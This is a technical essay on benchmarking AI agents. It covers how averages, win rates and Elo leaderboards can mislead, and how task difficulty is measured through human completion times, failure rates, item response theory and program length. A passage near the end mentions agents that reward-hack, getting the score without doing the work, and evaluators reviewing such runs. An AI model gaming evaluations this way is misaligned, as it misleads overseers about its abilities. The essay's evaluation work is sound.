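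The median depends only on the middle of the list. The spike agent's median would not change if it fell from 0.2 to 0 in three of its weak environments, or if it lost its score of 40. The interquartile mean uses more of the data but can also miss large changes. If an agent scores 0.5 in six environments and 0 in the two hardest, then improves to a perfect 1 in those two, its mean rises from 0.375 to 0.625. Its interquartile mean stays at 0.5, because the two improved scores move from the discarded bottom quarter to the discarded top quarter. The interquartile mean is therefore a poor choice for judging whether an agent has acquired a rare and dangerous ability.

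Capping removes the difference between 1 and 40. The geometric mean keeps it but measures improvement by ratio, so going from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as going from 40 to 80. It also gives B a score of zero because B never solves a very hard task, despite B's 95% success rate on easy ones. A pass mark counts only differences that cross it, and where it is set changes the result here, since A passes more tasks at 0.5 and B passes more at 0.8.

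The interquartile mean also depends on whether the evaluator first averages the runs within each task. The table uses each task's success rate, and B comes out ahead. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* averages the middle half of all individual runs. For both A and B, 60 of every 100 runs score 1 and 40 score 0. Removing the lowest 25 and the highest 25 leaves 35 successes and 15 failures, so both agents get 0.70.

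If a single number has to represent typical performance across games with very different scales, the interquartile mean or a capped mean is probably better than the plain human-normalised mean. But as agents A and B show, you can't tell from any of these averages which games an agent does well on. Even a summary that gives the two agents different scores does so without using the difficulty labels.

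### Atari and performance profiles

For years, Atari games were a standard test in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers usually compared methods by their mean or median score over the games, often on the human-normalised scale. A few games with scores many times human level could largely determine the mean, as the spike agent's one good environment does.

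In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal et al. (2021) also objected that researchers reported single figures without showing how much they might vary, even though most comparisons used only a few runs because training took a lot of compute. They reanalysed published results on Atari and two other suites and found discrepancies in earlier comparisons. They proposed reporting an interval around each aggregate, using the interquartile mean, and plotting performance profiles.

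A performance profile shows the fraction of runs that score above each possible threshold $\tau$:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}(z_{t,r} > \tau)$$

Here there are $N$ environments with $M$ runs in each, $z_{t,r}$ is the converted score of run $r$ in environment $t$, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If one agent's curve is above another's at every threshold, all the averages described above rank that agent at least as high, as long as the evaluator applies them to the same pool of individual runs. Averaging the runs within each environment first can give a different result. A and B each succeed in 60% of their runs, so their curves are identical, but B has a higher interquartile mean in the table because that mean is calculated from the success rate on each task. Where two curves cross, the choice of average can change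 which agent ranks higher, even for the same pool of runs. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, the steady agent's curve is at 100% and the spike agent's is at 12.5%, but at a threshold of 1, the steady agent's curve has dropped to zero and the spike agent's is still at 12.5%.

A performance profile is much more informative than a single number, but it sorts results by the score an agent reached, whereas a difficulty profile sorts them by how hard the environment was. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 in four easy environments and 0.1 in four hard ones, and another scores 0.1 in the easy ones and 0.9 in the hard ones. Their performance profiles are identical because the formula doesn't use the difficulty of an environment.

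### Win rates and the choice of rivals

Ranks offer a way to avoid reference scores altogether. An evaluator can compare the agents within each environment and record only who did better. The *win rate* of agent $i$ among $m$ agents is the share of these comparisons that it wins:

$$W_i = \frac{1}{(m-1)N}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_{i,t} > s_{j,t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_{i,t} = s_{j,t})\right]$$

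This version of the win rate counts a tie as half a win, as Zhang and colleagues do. Environments can report points, seconds or percentages, as long as the evaluator knows whether higher or lower is better. The spike agent beats the steady agent in one environment out of eight, so its win rate is 12.5%. B beats A on the 40 easy tasks, ties on the 30 moderate ones and loses on the other 30, so B's win rate is 55%.

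Counting only wins treats a narrow win the same as a large one. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play strategic games for chips, ranks the models by their margins because they were told to maximise expected chips. A ranking fitted to wins alone has a rank correlation of only 0.77 with the official one, because it favours models that win often by small amounts. Neither ranking is wrong in general, but a model that followed its instructions could rank lower if the evaluator counted only wins.

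The treatment of ties can also change how much hard tasks matter. Suppose ten agents attempt an easy pass/fail task that nine of them pass and a hard one that only one passes. If a tie counts as half a win, an agent that passes has a win rate 0.56 higher than one that fails, on either task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives no credit for a tie, which makes the gap 0.1 on the easy task and 0.9 on the hard one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as a full win, which makes the gap 0.9 on the easy task and 0.1 on the hard one. Both papers deal mainly with accuracies on whole datasets, where exact ties are uncommon, so the choice of rule matters less there than on pass/fail tasks.

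A model's win rate also depends on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models, here K, L and M, on nine tasks. Four tasks rank them K, L, M, three rank them L, M, K, and two rank them M, K, L. K and L tie with 10 wins each, and M has 7. They then add a fourth model that loses to L on all nine tasks but to K on only six. L now has 19 wins and K has 16 (the paper prints 17, which doesn't affect the order). L has moved ahead of K even though neither model's scores have changed and the new model ranks below both.

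Comparing models two at a time removes this dependence but may not produce a consistent ranking. Here, K beats L on six of the nine tasks, L beats M on seven, and M beats K on five, so each model loses to another on a majority of tasks.

Zhang and Hardt connect both difficulties to *Arrow's impossibility theorem*, a result from the theory of voting. In their analogy the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no method that uses only the rankings on each task can satisfy all of the following conditions:

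- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models take part.
- The method produces a consistent ranking for every possible pattern of task rankings.

Win rates violate the condition about other models, and pairwise majorities sometimes fail to produce a ranking.

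The theorem doesn't show how often this happens in real benchmarks. Zhang and Hardt tested eleven benchmarks of older systems. For each, they ranked the top fifth of the models, then searched for lower-ranked models whose addition would change that order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. However, seven of the eleven had only 26 models, so each list had about five models and half its length was only two places. The search also looked for the worst case rather than a typical one.

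More broadly, they found that rankings are less stable on benchmarks whose tasks disagree more. They found a similar pattern in seven benchmarks that average scores when they replaced some of each task's correct labels with random ones. Random labels pull all the scores on a task closer together, which affects the ranking in the same way as reducing the task's weight. They allowed weight reductions of 99% or more, so the result mostly confirms that an average over conflicting tasks depends heavily on its weights, as in the example of A and B.

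Leaderboards built from head-to-head contests also depend on who takes part. Many use Elo ratings, which estimate each player's strength from its wins and losses. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) compares rankings with and without particular models and finds that 42% of the remaining models gain at least one place from the presence of a single other model. The presence of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the most contests, raises six models by one to three places. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) removes the most influential player from each of seven sets of contests, two of them from sport. In the largest changes it reports, one player moves 13 places and six of the top ten are replaced. The rating method doesn't cause all of this movement, because removing a player also removes data about the remaining players. *Leaderboard Hacking*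 checks for this by removing equal numbers of contests at random, and still finds that 38% of the models have a larger effect than random removal can produce.

*Age of LLM* (2026) ranks models by points per match in a two-player strategy game. Scores from a newer game leaderboard like this one may establish little about which model is better, even before they are put on a common scale or averaged. GPT-5.5 is first after winning all seven of its matches, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 59% to 100%. Points per match don't account for who the opponents were, so the benchmark also includes a ranking that adjusts for them. The adjusted estimates for the top three models overlap, so they can't be used to rank those three.

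### Replies to the voting result

Arrow's theorem covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real benchmarks may not produce the patterns that make majority votes inconsistent. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which pairwise majorities always give a consistent ranking. One is that the models can be placed along a line so that, for each task, models rank lower the further they are in either direction from some point on that line. Across many sets of models tested on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, majorities gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size.

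The voters in that study are metrics within one subject, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, rather than tasks, so the 93.7% doesn't carry over directly to a suite of easy and hard environments. Majorities always gave a consistent ranking when all three voters measured accuracy, but did so in 80.8% of cases when one measured accuracy and two measured efficiency. Voters that measure nearly the same thing rarely produce a cycle, which fits Zhang and Hardt's finding about disagreement between tasks.

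For the cases that fail, *Beyond Arrow* also suggests looking for a model that beats every other one, even if the rest of the ranking is inconsistent. If no such model exists, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside it. For K, L and M, that group would be all three.

The impossibility theorem applies only to methods that ignore the sizes of the differences between scores, so a method can also avoid it by using those sizes. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) makes this point and notes that a lead of 0.0001 is very different evidence from a lead of 1,000. An ordinary average uses the sizes, but it needs scores that are comparable across tasks, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference. Zhang and Hardt add that even on similar scales, a gain may be easier in one task than in another, so an average rewards agents for improving where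 improvement is easy.

A method may also be worth using even if it makes each model's result depend on its rivals. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues consider a developer who trains a model on some of a benchmark's tasks to come first. They calculated how many tasks this would take for each of 22 older models on the 57 MMLU subjects.

| Method of ranking | Subjects a typical model must train on | Share of the suite |
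|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 28% |
| Median score | 23 | 40% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 51% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 78% |

With a mean score, the developer can train on the subjects where the model is weakest and gain a lot from each. With a win rate, a perfect score is worth no more than a narrow lead, so the model has to overtake its rivals on many subjects. The calculation assumes that training on a subject raises its score to 100% and harms nothing else. Real training would often achieve less, so the counts are better for comparing methods than for predicting how many subjects a cheating developer would need. In both suites studied, one model beat every other on a majority of tasks, so pairwise voting found a clear winner.

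HELM, a long-running suite of language-model tests, began with win rates because its tests used different metrics, but in 2025 its HELM Capabilities leaderboard adopted the mean score. Gordienko and colleagues report that it changed because win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to tiny differences in score. Those seem good reasons for a public leaderboard that adds models every month. In a one-off comparison of a fixed set of agents, no later additions can change the win rates, and their resistance to outliers may matter more.

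### Scores that aren't comparable before conversion

All of these methods rely on sound input scores, but Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* that scores often aren't sound. They ran ten language models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, and traced how each answer became a score.

In one task, models identify the type of weakness behind a known vulnerability. The official scoring drops any answer the software can't read, then calculates accuracy on the rest. The software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were correct, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would have given 0.2%.

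Gemma-4 scored 100% on one benchmark, which counted only two of its answers, and 9.5% on another, which counts every question. Both scores are percentages, so an evaluator could average them without noticing this difference. Min-max scaling wouldn't help, because the scores already have the same range. When Berriche and colleagues reran both tests with consistent prompts, answer extraction and scoring, the gap shrank from 90.5 points to 7.4, with scores of 70.9% and 78.3%.

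They found the same kind of mismatch between scoring rules. Two benchmarks test whether a model can identify the group behind a cyberattack, but one accepts aliases and related groups, while the other accepts only a strict match. The choice of rule changes a model's score by as much as 70 points. In two other tasks, models estimate a vulnerability's severity. One reports the average error, where lower is better, and the other converts the error to a percentage, where higher is better. The ten models' ranks differ by up to five places between the two tasks. If an evaluator combined the raw results without reversing one of them, larger errors on the average-error task would raise a model's combined score.

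When Berriche and colleagues applied a standard procedure to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On the smallest benchmark, which has 100 questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that ranked high in the old one tended to rank low in the new one. The new rankings also depend on debatable choices, such as using a language model to read and judge the answers. Berriche and colleagues present their procedure as a diagnostic tool rather than a universally correct one. They recommend that evaluators store the raw outputs, so that anyone who disagrees with a scoring rule can apply another without running the models again.

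## Measuring how difficult each environment is

The tasks that agents A and B attempted came with difficulty labels. On a real benchmark, an evaluator has to assign those labels, and they are useful only if they predict failure, preferably for agents first tested after the labels were assigned. The evaluator can time people on each task, count how often agents fail it, fit a statistical model to the agents' results, or look for the simplest strategy that does well enough. These methods can rank the same tasks differently.

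### Timing people

A task that takes a skilled person eight hours is probably harder for an agent than one that takes five minutes. METR uses this idea to track AI agents' progress, and it hires people to find out how long its tasks take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR did this for its first suite of 170 software and research tasks, which take people between one second and 30 hours.

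The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. On most of the longer tasks, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks with a more precise tool. In total, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

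METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Completion times tend to vary by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, and Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better than the ordinary mean. They define difficulty as the logarithm of the time, so each doubling of the time adds the same amount of difficulty.

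The suite has since grown to 228 tasks, some of which lack a usable timing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR relies on an expert's time estimate for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded at them.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, and two others give up but would have needed 12 hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is 3 hours, but it would have been 6 if all four had finished. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. They still prefer to drop the failures, because many had causes that don't apply to an AI agent. The pay scheme, for instance, encouraged people to give up early and move on to a task they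 were more likely to finish. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) partly corrects for the bias on one computer-use benchmark by dividing the human times by people's success rate of 72%.

Human time also depends on which humans do the task. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One issue, which required simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The agents of the time never completed it in about 30 runs. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a "two-hour task" should mean two hours for a competent newcomer.

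Even when human completion times are measured perfectly, tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that because METR doesn't model this variation, it overstates by roughly a factor of ten the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Some tasks that take people a long time are also easy for a machine. Epoch AI points out that AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

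The long tasks that evaluators most need for testing strong agents are also the hardest to time. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Counting how often agents fail

An evaluator who has already run many agents can use their failure rate as the difficulty instead of human times. If 20 agents each attempt a task once and 15 fail, the task's difficulty is 0.75. Shi and colleagues defined difficulty this way, as one minus the average score.

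Defining a task's difficulty as the fraction of agents that fail it is circular, because agents then fail hard tasks by definition. Each agent's result also affects the difficulty of the tasks it is judged on. Suppose only one of five agents, X, solves a task. The task's difficulty is 0.8, but it would be 1.0 based on the other four agents alone, so X's success makes the task look easier and X's result less impressive. The evaluator could leave X out when calculating difficulties for X, but then each agent would be judged on a slightly different scale. Using a separate, fixed group of agents to set the difficulties avoids both problems, at least until agents improve so much that the group is out of date.

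The measured difficulty also depends on which agents are in the group. Adding weak agents usually raises the difficulty of most tasks, and adding agents trained for legal work lowers the difficulty of legal tasks relative to coding tasks. Hernández-Orallo considered avoiding the choice of group by averaging over all possible agents, with more weight on those that are shorter when written as programs. However, the results of the very shortest programs would then dominate the average.

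Failure rates also can't rank tasks by difficulty when every agent fails them. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that involve using online tools such as databases and file stores. About 230 of the tasks (31%) were not solved by any model, so they all have a measured difficulty of exactly 1, though some may be slightly too hard for current models and others far too hard.

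Part of this comes from a strict definition of "solved", which requires a model to succeed in all three of its attempts. If each of the 24 models has a 20% chance of succeeding in any given attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, there is an 82% chance that no model will solve it. The task will then look as hard as an impossible one. Counting individual successful attempts would distinguish some of these tasks from impossible ones.

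Other tasks may be unsolved because they are faulty. The benchmark's software builds each task from a recorded solution, and in 104 of the 750 tasks that solution doesn't meet the task's own scoring requirements. Those tasks are 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model, so they make up roughly two-fifths of the unsolved tasks. The automatic scorer is also strict. People reviewed 461 of one strong model's results that the scorer had failed, and they would have passed 230 of them. A task with a high failure rate may therefore be hard, faulty or too strictly scored, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

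A measure that doesn't depend on agents' success can at least suggest which unsolved tasks are harder. In DynamicMCPBench, models solve 39% of the tasks that need a chain of one or two tools, 23% of those that need three or four, and 13% of those that need five or more. Among the unsolved tasks, those with longer chains are probably harder, although the benchmark's results can't confirm this until some model solves a few of them.

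### Fitting difficulty and ability together

*Item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for testing people, estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of agents together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or *Rasch* model, gives the probability that an agent succeeds as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\eta - \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the agent's ability and $\alpha$ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding. An agent with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a task of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3.

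The two-parameter model adds a slope $\beta$ for each task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\beta(\eta - \alpha))$$

A task with a high slope separates agents just below its difficulty from those just above it.

| Task | Difficulty | Task's slope | Success rate at ability 0 | Success rate at ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Sharp | 1 | 3 | 5% | 95% |

These two tasks have the same difficulty number, but the sharp one is harder for the weaker agent and easier for the stronger one. So in the two-parameter model, the difficulty number alone may not determine which of two tasks is harder.

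The evaluator can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. This is particularly useful when agents have attempted different tasks. If agents of ability 2 fail half the time on one task and agents of ability 0 fail half the time on another, the tasks have equal failure rates but difficulties of 2 and 0. The evaluator needs other results that connect the two groups, such as results on tasks both attempted, to learn that they differ in ability.

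If every agent attempts every task equally often, the one-parameter model puts the tasks in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the distances between them. The model's distances are more stable than differences in failure rates when the group of agents changes. Take two tasks with difficulties 0 and 2. Agents of ability 1 fail them 27% and 73% of the time, a gap of 46 points. Agents of ability 4 fail them 2% and 12% of the time, a gap of 10 points. With enough runs, an evaluator who fitted the one-parameter model to either group would find a difference in difficulty of 2.

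That stability depends on the model fitting the agents, and it doesn't fit A and B. A solves 70% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, which implies a difference in difficulty of 0.85. B solves 95% and 20%, which implies 4.33. A population of agents like A would therefore produce a much narrower range of difficulties than a population like B. Fitting both agents together doesn't solve the problem. Because they succeed equally often on the same tasks, the one-parameter model gives them equal ability and predicts equal success rates on every task. The two-parameter model can give them different abilities, but then it predicts that the more able agent does better on every task, which is also wrong.

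The IRT scale has no natural zero either. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. If an evaluator adds new agents and refits the model, the old and new numbers are comparable only if something stays fixed, such as the difficulties of a set of tasks.

METR's method is a variant of IRT that avoids some of these problems. Kwa and colleagues set the difficulty of each task in advance from its human time, and give a slope to each agent instead of each task:

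$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}(\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the human time and $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent's estimate doesn't depend on which other agents are included. Agents can have different slopes, so their curves can cross, as A's and B's do. The drawback is that an error in a task's human time becomes an error in its estimated difficulty, and the agents' results can't correct it.

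Ordinary IRT gives an infinite difficulty to any task that every agent fails, because raising the difficulty always improves the model's fit to those failures. An evaluator can get a finite estimate by assuming that some difficulties are more plausible than others. But unless that assumption uses other information about the tasks, it gives no reason to rate one unsolved task as harder than another that the same agents failed equally often.

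### The simplest policy that does well enough

Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty by the solution instead of by anyone's results. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and one can write it as a computer program. The difficulty of an environment $\mu$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the pass mark there:

$$h(\mu) = \min\{L(\pi) : \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)] \geq 1-\varepsilon\}$$

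$L(\pi)$ is the length of program $\pi$ in bits, and the program's expected response must reach the same pass mark as before. Suppose the shortest program that averages at least 0.75 is 2 bits long, and the shortest that averages at least 0.9 is 12 bits long. The environment's difficulty is then 2 if the pass mark is 0.75 and 12 if it is 0.9.

This definition separates the difficulty of an environment from its complexity. A maze with a million randomly placed walls would take an enormous description, but if anyone can escape it by keeping one hand on the left-hand wall, the program that solves it is very short. However intricate an environment is, it is as easy as possible if it gives full marks whatever the agent does. The distinction didn't matter in the C-test, the early test with letter sequences, because the shortest program that generates a sequence is also what the subject needs to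 continue it.

Program length alone can understate the difficulty of an environment with simple rules but a hard solution. Chess has short rules, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the search would take impossibly long. Hernández-Orallo therefore also considers adding the binary logarithm of the program's expected number of steps to its length. A 100-bit program that needs $2^{300}$ steps then scores 400, while a 200-bit program that needs $2^{20}$ steps scores 220. The environment's difficulty is 220 unless another program scores lower.

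The main obstacle is finding the shortest acceptable program. Hernández-Orallo quotes other researchers as saying that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program in the C-test takes more than 2 trillion program executions. He replies that test designers can do this work in advance, and that a few tasks of known difficulty are more useful than thousands of uninformative ones. His argument is fair for small artificial environments, but nobody could carry out such a search for a realistic software project.

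The definition also gives strange results for a single fixed question. A program that always answers "C" takes only a few bits and passes any multiple-choice question whose answer is C, however hard the question is. The measure makes more sense for an environment whose details vary from run to run, so that a program can't just store the answer. Its most useful lesson for designers of current benchmarks is probably that adding rules, files or rooms to an environment doesn't necessarily make it harder.

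### Checking human time against agents' results

METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with the results of 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a single curve, fitted to all the models together, that can bend but never go down.

They did this in two ways. One simply puts the curve in place of the logarithm of human time. The other is a full IRT model, in which each task has its own difficulty:

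$$\alpha_{\text{task}} = f(\log_2 t_{\text{task}}) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}$$

The curve $f$ gives the expected difficulty for a task of that length. The family effect covers what related tasks have in common, and the task effect covers whatever makes this task unusually easy or hard. All the AI models and tasks share one slope. An agent's repeated runs at a task tend to have the same outcome, and the statistical model allows for this too. All runs had the same outcome in 83% of agent–task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and the straight-line model's success rates were right. Six runs at one task therefore give less information than six independent observations.

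The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take people 5 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take them 20 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the curve flattens, but Kwa and colleagues may have found part of the explanation. They watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This adds to the human time without making the task harder.

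To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways and weighted the tasks in three, which gave 12 measures. Both of their versions had better point estimates than the straight-line method on all 12. Much of the gain came from six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three methods give nearly the same curves. The correction therefore matters more for sorting tasks by difficulty or tracing past progress than for measuring today's best agents.

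They propose two tests for any outside measure of difficulty, such as human time. *Predictiveness* is how well the measure predicts which tasks agents fail. They check it by plotting each task's fitted difficulty against its human time and comparing the steepness of the curve with that of a line on which human time would account for half of the variation in difficulty. *Comparability* means that equal steps on the measure correspond to equal steps in difficulty. Human time predicts failure well over METR's whole suite but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, and because the curve is flat there, human time fails on comparability.

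Passing both tests wouldn't by itself make human time a valid measure. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that one difficulty number per task and one ability number per agent are enough, and that human time means the same thing for every task and has been measured well. The contractors' slow times on METR's own code are a reason to doubt the last assumption. The curve also might not stay straight beyond the roughly 30 hours that the current tasks cover.

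### Where human time predicts little

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker guide to its difficulty in other fields. METR examined the link between task length and difficulty on existing benchmarks in several fields. It considered the link too weak to use if doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. Competitive programming passed easily, possibly because its longer problems are also harder in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the link weakened as models approached the top of the scale, because the best ones did almost as well on long questions as on short ones.

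Video length only weakly predicted how hard models found questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR also ran another older model on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that marks which parts of each video are relevant. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. However, METR had no timings of people answering the questions, and video length may be a poor substitute, since someone who can skip through an hour-long video may need only a few minutes.

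*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, from more than 60,000 ratings of work by 41 language models on over 6,000 kinds of text-based job task. People with experience of the job judged whether a manager would accept each response without edits, and reported how long the task takes a person. A tenfold increase in human time lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimate on METR's data, the same increase would lower it from 60% to about 34%.

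They also fitted a separate slope for each of 22 job families, and in half of them they found no statistically significant link between human time and success. A link may still exist in some of these families. Legal work, for example, had only 600 ratings, and its estimate is too uncertain to exclude a slope as steep as the overall one. The result for healthcare practitioners is stronger evidence of no link, since it comes from 5,235 ratings and the estimated slope is close to zero. In computing and mathematics, the link is significant but still far weaker than in METR's data, so the difference from METR's results isn't simply due to comparing software with other work.

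Inaccurate times could explain some of the gap, because random errors make any link look weaker. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the reported times would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 in the median case to account for all of it, which they consider implausible. The tasks may matter more. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed and asked for a response of at most 700 words. If a person spends most of a 20-hour task gathering information or dealing with colleagues, much of that work was done before the model started. Human time might therefore predict success better if the models had to do the whole job.

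### Choosing a measure

The time humans take to complete a task is usually the best starting point for measuring difficulty when comparing agents over several years. It doesn't change when new agents arrive, and it can rank tasks that no agent has solved. The evaluator should time the same kind of people throughout and plot agents' success against human time before relying on these times. If success hardly falls as tasks get longer, sorting the tasks by time will give every agent a nearly flat difficulty profile, even if some tasks are far harder than others.

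Without human completion times, the evaluator has to estimate difficulty from agents' results. If every agent has attempted every task, failure rates are good enough for sorting tasks into a few broad levels. Item response theory (IRT) is worth the extra work when agents have attempted different tasks or when the evaluator needs to know how much harder one task is than another. With either method, it is better to estimate difficulties using agents other than the ones being compared, and then keep those estimates fixed. The evaluator should also inspect tasks that every agent fails before labelling them very hard, since many may be broken.

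An evaluator who has both human times and agents' results should probably combine them, as Nguyen and Fithian's IRT model does. Human time provides a first estimate of each task's difficulty, which the agents' results raise or lower. A task that no agent solves still gets a finite difficulty, based partly on how long it takes people. Policy length is a practical measure only for small artificial environments, where a computer can search the possible programs.

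If different kinds of agents consistently find different tasks hard, none of these measures will produce a difficulty ranking that fits them all. The evaluator may then need a rubric that rates each task separately on several demands.

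## Building and reading a difficulty profile

Once every task has a difficulty number, an evaluator can group the tasks into levels and plot each agent's success rate at each level. Some levels will probably have few tasks, and a broken task looks the same on the plot as a hard one, so preparing the tasks and interpreting the plot matter more than drawing it.

### From difficulty numbers to a plot

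The evaluator should set each task's difficulty and the boundaries between levels before looking at the results of the agents being compared. Someone who already knows which hard tasks agent A solved could move a boundary to make A's lead look larger or smaller.

Evaluators should also remove broken tasks before the comparison. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the old tasks and changed another 53, usually because the task had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or an easy way to *reward-hack* it, which means getting the score without doing the work. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) cites a review that found validity failures in seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. Some let a trivial agent pass, and others gave credit for incorrect work.

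*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) recommends using as many difficulty levels as possible, to approach a continuous scale, but more levels means fewer tasks in each. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the 95% interval extends about 26 percentage points either way with 10 tasks, 20 points with 20 tasks, 15 with 40 and 10 with 100. Very high success rates need far more tasks. METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks per level. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time, if the tasks were independent. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of faults, since a perfect agent would score only 98% if 2% of them were impossible.

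Inaccurate difficulty labels are another reason to keep levels wide. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. If each level covered only a doubling in human time, many tasks would end up in the wrong level. Nguyen and Fithian plot success rates from METR's data using levels that each span a factor of 4.

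Each agent should then attempt every task several times, with the same limits on time and computation. METR makes six runs per task, checks whether the agent had enough tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and has several people review any run that looks like a reward hack. Comparisons between models should also use the same harness. When METR switched to new evaluation software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old one.

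To get the profile, the evaluator averages the runs on each task and then averages the task scores in each level, so a task with ten runs counts no more than a task with three. The plot should show an interval around each level's average and the number of tasks in that level.

### How much the example suite can establish

Suppose the invented agents A and B, which tie at 60% overall, attempted each of their 100 tasks once.

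| Level | Tasks | A solves | 95% interval for A | B solves | 95% interval for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 28 | 55–82% | 38 | 83–99% |
| Moderate | 30 | 18 | 42–75% | 18 | 42–75% |
| Hard | 20 | 10 | 30–70% | 4 | 8–42% |
| Very hard | 10 | 4 | 17–69% | 0 | 0–28% |

These are *Wilson intervals*. For an observed success rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ tasks, the ends of the interval are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

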